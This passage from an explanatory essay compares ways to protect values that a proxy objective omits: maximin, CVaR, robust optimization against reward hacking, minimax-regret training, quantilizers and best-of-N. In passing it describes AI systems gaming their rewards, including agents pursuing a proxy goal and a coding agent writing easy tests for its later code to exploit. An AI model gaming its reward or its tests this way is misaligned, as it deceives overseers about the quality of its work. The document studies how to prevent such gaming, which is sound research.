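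Their third remedy combines the other two. In each round, the proxy includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the machine holds everything else fixed. According to Proposition 5, the world then converges to the best feasible state, because trades between two attributes can always improve the current state until all the attributes are equally sensitive. Neither of the other methods has this guarantee, but the combination requires a person to rank every attribute by sensitivity at every step and the machine to hold the rest of the world fixed.

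### Whether a minimum throws away what people know

Armstrong argues against worst-case designs in the essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He sorts the variables a system might affect into three kinds. The first kind add value roughly in proportion to their size. The second kind are necessary, like the existence of conscious minds, and if one of them goes negative, everything of the first kind becomes worthless. The third kind, like suffering, cause harm that grows exponentially once they go below zero. The system has a list of candidates for each kind and knows how many on each list matter, but not which ones.

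Averaging over all the possibilities weights each proportional variable by its chance of mattering. If a candidate for a necessary variable goes negative, the value of the proportional variables is multiplied by one minus the chance that the candidate is truly necessary. Maximizing the minimum instead treats every candidate as certainly necessary. In Armstrong's example, only one of a trillion trillion candidates matters, but a system that maximizes the minimum would not risk any of them, whatever it could gain.

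Maximizing the minimum can also be reckless, though people usually adopt the rule out of caution. Once a necessary candidate is negative, everything else is worth nothing on the worst account. The system would then give up almost all other value for a minute chance of restoring the candidate, which is the fanatical pattern of reasoning again.

Armstrong argues more generally that taking the minimum discards what people know about trade-offs. If someone has reason to think averaging will go wrong in some situation, she can ask how bad the failure would be and how much she would give up to avoid it, then include the answer in the average. If she has no such reason, he doubts that taking the minimum would protect her. He says this argument is not fully proven, and he concedes a practical case for the minimum, since people may make mistakes by being too clever when they try to write down every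 trade-off.

The two-good example supports him, because averaging can reproduce both robust designs in it, given the right credence. His own model is less reassuring about essential values. If a person thinks that y has a 1 per cent chance of being necessary, averaging gives y up for any gain of more than about 1 per cent in everything else. That is correct if the credence is accurate, but a person who had meant 20 per cent would have wanted a very different system. Maximising the minimum gives the same system for either credence, because the minimum does not depend on it.

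Armstrong also shows that classing a necessary variable as proportional is far more dangerous than other errors, because the system can then sacrifice it for gains elsewhere, much as if nobody had listed it. Misjudging how many variables matter usually changes the result only modestly. A variable can be on more than one list, so a designer who is unsure whether y is essential can put it on both. Armstrong accepts that neither averaging nor taking the minimum protects a variable that is on no list.

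A commenter under the essay replies that an adversary may choose the true variables. He imagines a driver who must cross ground where an opponent has laid a known number of landmines. If the opponent is trying to maximize the chance of an explosion, the driver can't work out where the mines are from probability theory alone. She has to find the distribution of mines that is worst for her, which looks a lot like using the minimum.

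Nobody chooses human values in order to defeat a machine, so the landmine case does not transfer directly, but a weaker version may. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, warns that a system's own optimization can produce adversaries, but only when that optimization is powerful. If so, a design's flaws will be concentrated in the plans that the search favours. Even so, the driver's answer is an average over the worst credible distribution of mines, and Armstrong could accept it as an improved average.

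### Averaging over the bad tail

A designer can compromise between averaging and maximin by averaging only the worst outcomes. Financial risk managers use two measures that focus on the worst outcomes. *Value at risk* at the 5 per cent level is the outcome that separates the worst 5 per cent from the rest. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of that worst 5 per cent. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies both measures to uncertainty about rewards and prefers CVaR because value at risk ignores outcomes rarer than the cut-off.

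This difference is decisive when the credence that the omitted values are essential is 1 per cent. Value at risk at the 5 per cent level is then −0.35 for the pure proxy, the same as the outcome if the goods are substitutable, so it does not reflect the possible loss of 98 points.

When there are only two accounts, the definition of CVaR matters. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a formula that also works for a short list of accounts. In effect, it fills the worst 5 per cent with the essential account's 1 per cent and takes the other 4 from the substitutable account. The proxy's CVaR is then 0.2 × (−98.3) + 0.8 × (−0.35), or about −19.9. Averaging all outcomes no better than the value at risk would instead give the ordinary expected change of −1.33, because both of the proxy's outcomes qualify.

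*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes CVaR as an expectation under a worst-case distortion of the probabilities, which can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most one over the size of the tail. With a 5 per cent tail, that limit is 20, so a credence of 1 per cent can count as at most 20 per cent. The next table shows where a system that maximizes CVaR would stop for a person with 1 per cent credence that the omitted values are essential.

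| Share of outcomes averaged | Effective credence in essentiality | Level of y at which it stops | Change if substitutable | Change if essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary averaging) | 1% | 0.52 | +0.24 | −0.45 |
| Worst 10% | 10% | 0.61 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| Worst 5% | 20% | 0.68 | +0.21 | −0.08 |
| Worst 1% | 100% | 0.88 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

A 5 per cent tail reduces the loss by more than four-fifths if y is essential, and increases it by about 0.03 points if the goods are substitutable. The change is worthwhile for anyone who only guessed the 1 per cent.

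But CVaR makes the fanaticism problem worse. On the steepest account considered earlier, with an elasticity of ⅕, a one-in-a-million credence added 25 points to the expected loss. With a 5 per cent tail, it can add about 500 points to the CVaR. CVaR magnifies the rarest outcomes, which tail discounting drops, so someone who wants CVaR's caution needs to limit the steepness of the accounts first.

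### Robust training in practice

Two recent lines of work train systems this way. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to a continuum of reward functions. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving, and assume that the true reward has some correlation r with the proxy across the situations this policy visits. The system then maximizes its reward under the worst reward function with that correlation.

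They solve the inner problem exactly. Let g be the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy, and let D measure how far its mix of situations departs from the reference policy's. The improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations too, is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

The first term is the gain that the correlation guarantees, and the second is the largest reduction in that gain under the worst-case true reward. D is at least g². With r = 0.4, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation is sure to improve the true reward only if D is below about 1.19, so almost all its departure from the reference policy must be in directions that raise the proxy.

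The method requires every candidate reward to have the same mean and variance under the reference policy, which gives them a common baseline and scale. That makes the worst case well defined, but the method inherits the weakness of equal variance. If people have always had plenty of an essential value, it hardly varies under the reference policy, so ordinary situations don't reveal how steep its loss would be.

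Liu and colleagues tested their method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and watering tomatoes, and on a language model trained with human feedback. It gave better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalizes departures from the reference policy, and its true rewards were competitive. A version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did best when those features were the right ones. When the test used features that training had left out, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions, this version's advantage shrank, while the general version lost little. These results suggest that assuming a form for human values helps a worst-case design less when the list of features is incomplete.

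The guarantee does not cover situations that the reference policy never visits, because the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. In theory, this should keep the system away from them entirely. In the experiments, some policies still visited these situations, which are the ones that matter most for an omitted value. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately. They found that more thorough training of the network that estimates D made such visits much rarer.

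*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) chooses training levels by regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. An agent can learn the wrong goal when the right one and a proxy lead to the same behaviour in nearly all its training. In a maze game called Cheese in the Corner, for instance, it may learn to head for the corner instead of the cheese. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and an agent that pursues the proxy has high regret mainly on the rare levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. When these made up 1 per cent of levels in that game, agents trained with every regret-based method learned the true goal, while agents trained on randomly chosen levels did not.

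In most cases the adversary chose the revealing levels far more often than chance, so a rare situation can shape what a system learns if someone deliberately looks for it. But the 1 per cent here is a share of training levels, and the true reward is available on all of them. If the reward leaves out y, an agent that destroys y has zero regret, so the adversary cannot use regret to find the levels where this happens.

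### Limiting how hard a system optimizes

The remaining approach protects omitted values without listing them. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, presents Jessica Taylor's idea of a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

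Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost, for any cost function, is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q is 10 per cent, picking from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. The bound therefore holds even for costs that nobody has thought of.

Suppose that one in 10,000 actions in the base distribution drives y to 0.01, and that these actions have the highest proxy scores. If y is essential, the expected loss from these actions is about 0.01 points under the base distribution. A 10 per cent quantilizer picks one of them with probability 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of about 0.1 points. A 1 per cent quantilizer has an expected loss of about 1 point, four times the system's maximum gain if the goods are substitutable. A plain maximizer always picks one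 and loses 98 points.

*When to use quantilization*, an online essay, explains when this trade is worth making. It divides what people want into an explicit reward that the designer writes down and an implicit one that she leaves out. It assumes that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but does not often commit them herself. If the implicit reward can make an action much worse than it looks but never much better, Taylor's results show that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee available. A strategy risks unlimited loss if it puts far more weight on some action than the base distribution does. Rewarding a system partly for imitating people does not avoid this, because the system still tends to settle on one fixed action.

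That asymmetry matches the essential account, in which losses are unlimited but gains are limited. If losses are limited, the essay instead recommends either plain optimization or imitation, depending on the sizes involved. If hidden gains and hidden losses are both unlimited, ordinary behaviour may already contain enormous harms offset by enormous benefits. A quantilizer could increase the harms while losing the benefits, so only exact imitation is safe. According to the essay, fully general, autonomous tasks are probably of this last kind, and it is an open question whether any important task fits Taylor's assumptions.

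The protection also depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap comes from. If people already wear y down in their ordinary behaviour, a system that copies and intensifies that behaviour will wear it down faster. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the example above shows one way that can happen. If a person acts once a day for 1,000 days, she has about a 10 per cent chance of ruining y at some point, but a 10 per cent quantilizer acting in her place has a 63 per cent chance.

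Language-model developers already use a method close to this one, called *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was, so Taylor's kind of bound applies with N in place of 1/q. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward that any method can reach for a given departure from the original model, and finds that best-of-N comes close to it. It also proves that a flawed reward does more damage as its errors grow and as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks. According to the same paper, combining several reward models reduces the damage, though in Liu and colleagues' language-model test such a combination improved the true reward only slightly.

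A bound of N times a small risk may still be too high, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the selection more pessimistic by subtracting a penalty from each answer's score. The penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, because reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. Unlike methods that look for disagreement among raters, this can help even when every rater overlooks y, because an answer that sacrifices y may still be unusual. The penalty does not screen out answers that sacrifice y but look typical.

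*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that developers need to both limit optimization and improve the reward, because limiting optimization does not fix an unreliable reward, and even a better-shaped reward fails if the system optimizes hard enough. How much such limits reduce performance is largely unknown. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that researchers have not tried most methods of this kind on frontier systems.

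The exception it names is training on approval, in which an overseer rewards each step of an agent's plan according to how sensible it looks to her, and the agent gets no reward for later outcomes. A coding agent that writes its own tests then gains nothing by writing easy ones for its later code to exploit. The overseer can also refuse to approve a step that would use up most of y, even though y is not in the objective, provided she can tell from the plan that it would.
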